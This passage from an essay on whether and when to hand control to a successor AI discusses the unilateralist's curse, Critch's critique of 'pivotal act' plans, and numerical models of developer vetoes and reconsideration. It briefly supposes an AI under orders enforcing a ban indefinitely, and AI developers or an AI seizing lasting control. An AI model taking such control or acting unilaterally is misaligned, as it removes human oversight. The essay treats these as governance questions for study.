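His argument also doesn't remove the curse, because the belief that things are bad enough to justify acting alone is itself an estimate. A mistake does less harm if it leaves the long-term future open, but milder mistakes are also more likely.

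Andrew Critch, who named successionism, argues in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) that a company does damage even by planning to shut down all its rivals. It would have to hire people who could tolerate hostility towards the rest of the world, and they would distrust outsiders and later each other. Once they had a powerful system, they would feel pressure to use it before rivals could defend themselves. Rivals who learned of the plan would fear for their own safety, race harder and take more risks.

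Critch accepts that humanity may need ways to shut down a runaway AI, for instance by disabling its hardware, but he objects to AI developers planning to do it themselves. He argues that before a company has an AI capable enough for a pivotal act, it will probably have other surprising capabilities. It can show these to influential people outside the industry, who can then help to regulate AI. A commenter replied that people who favour pivotal acts have considered this but are much more pessimistic about persuading institutions. The voluntary accord and proposed laws of 2026 partly support each side, since governments have begun to respond but none of those measures yet stops a handover.

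In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposes that many people and institutions change course through separate acts. This takes more coordination but may need less extreme risk-taking. It would also limit the curse, because the outcome would not depend on one person's estimate.

### How long a refusal lasts

The case for blocking depends heavily on the claim that people can revisit a refusal. Bentham's Bulldog partly doubts this. He says his arguments should make people somewhat worried about short-term efforts to prevent a handover, because such efforts lower the odds that one ever happens.

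This is hard to reconcile with his argument elsewhere in the essay that humans will probably stop making most of the important decisions in the long run, because AIs will be so much more capable. If some handover is nearly inevitable, refusing one this year can't much reduce the odds of one eventually happening. He could answer that a good handover isn't inevitable, and that people who refuse for too long may end up with a bad one. But that is a reason to use the delay well. He also remarks that in 500 years people will either know whether they have solved alignment or be dead, and he guesses that they will find out fairly soon after building advanced AI. If he is right, people who wait will learn whether they have solved alignment, which is what they most need to know.

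Suppose that all five developers must consent, and that they study the same successor afresh each year, with new, independent errors. A good successor with V = +1 has a 42% chance of approval in the first year, 81% within three years and 94% within five. A bad one with V = −1 has about one chance in 2,000 of approval within five years. If any developer may act alone, the bad one's chance rises from 58% in the first year to 99% within five. Repeated decisions therefore correct mistaken blocks, but make it more likely that a developer who can act alone will approve a bad successor.

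But real objections may not change from year to year. If the same developer makes the same error every time, the good successor's chance stays at 42% no matter how often the group reconsiders. A ban can also outlive its reasons if the people who enforce it come to depend on it for their jobs or power, and an AI with orders to keep humans in charge could enforce a ban indefinitely. Or humanity could die out while it waits, from a danger that a good successor would have prevented.

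A blocker therefore has to estimate how much of a good handover's value her refusal would destroy. The developer whose estimate of −1 is the lowest of five expects V to be +0.09 after adjusting for the others' approval. If her refusal would be final, she should consent. But if people will later find out whether the successor is good, and will accept it only if it is, she should refuse as long as the delay would destroy less than about 65% of a good handover's value. So even a developer who defers fully to the others' estimates can have a good reason to veto.

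The enormous benefits that Bentham's Bulldog expects don't necessarily change this, because a bad handover could take away people's chance of a good one, and they lose more if a good one is worth more. On his guesses, a human-controlled future is worth less than 1% of the best one. Suppose the best future is worth 100, a human-controlled one 1 and a bad handover 0, and that people who refuse a good successor have a 90% chance of accepting it later. If refusing a bad successor never led to a good one, a developer should consent whenever the candidate was more than about 9% likely to be good. But if people who refused a bad successor had a 50% chance of finding a good one afterwards, she would have to be about 84% sure.

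Wrongly blocking a handover is usually a smaller mistake than wrongly allowing one when the veto stops one particular successor, the handover would be permanent, and others can overrule the blocker once they know more. This no longer holds if enforcing the veto would require the blocker to seize lasting control, if a rival is about to hand over to something worse, or if only the successor could prevent a disaster in time. A blocker can also make her own mistake easier to correct. For example, an engineer who fears a handover could lock the system's weights away instead of destroying them, tell the public why, and let others decide when to unlock them.
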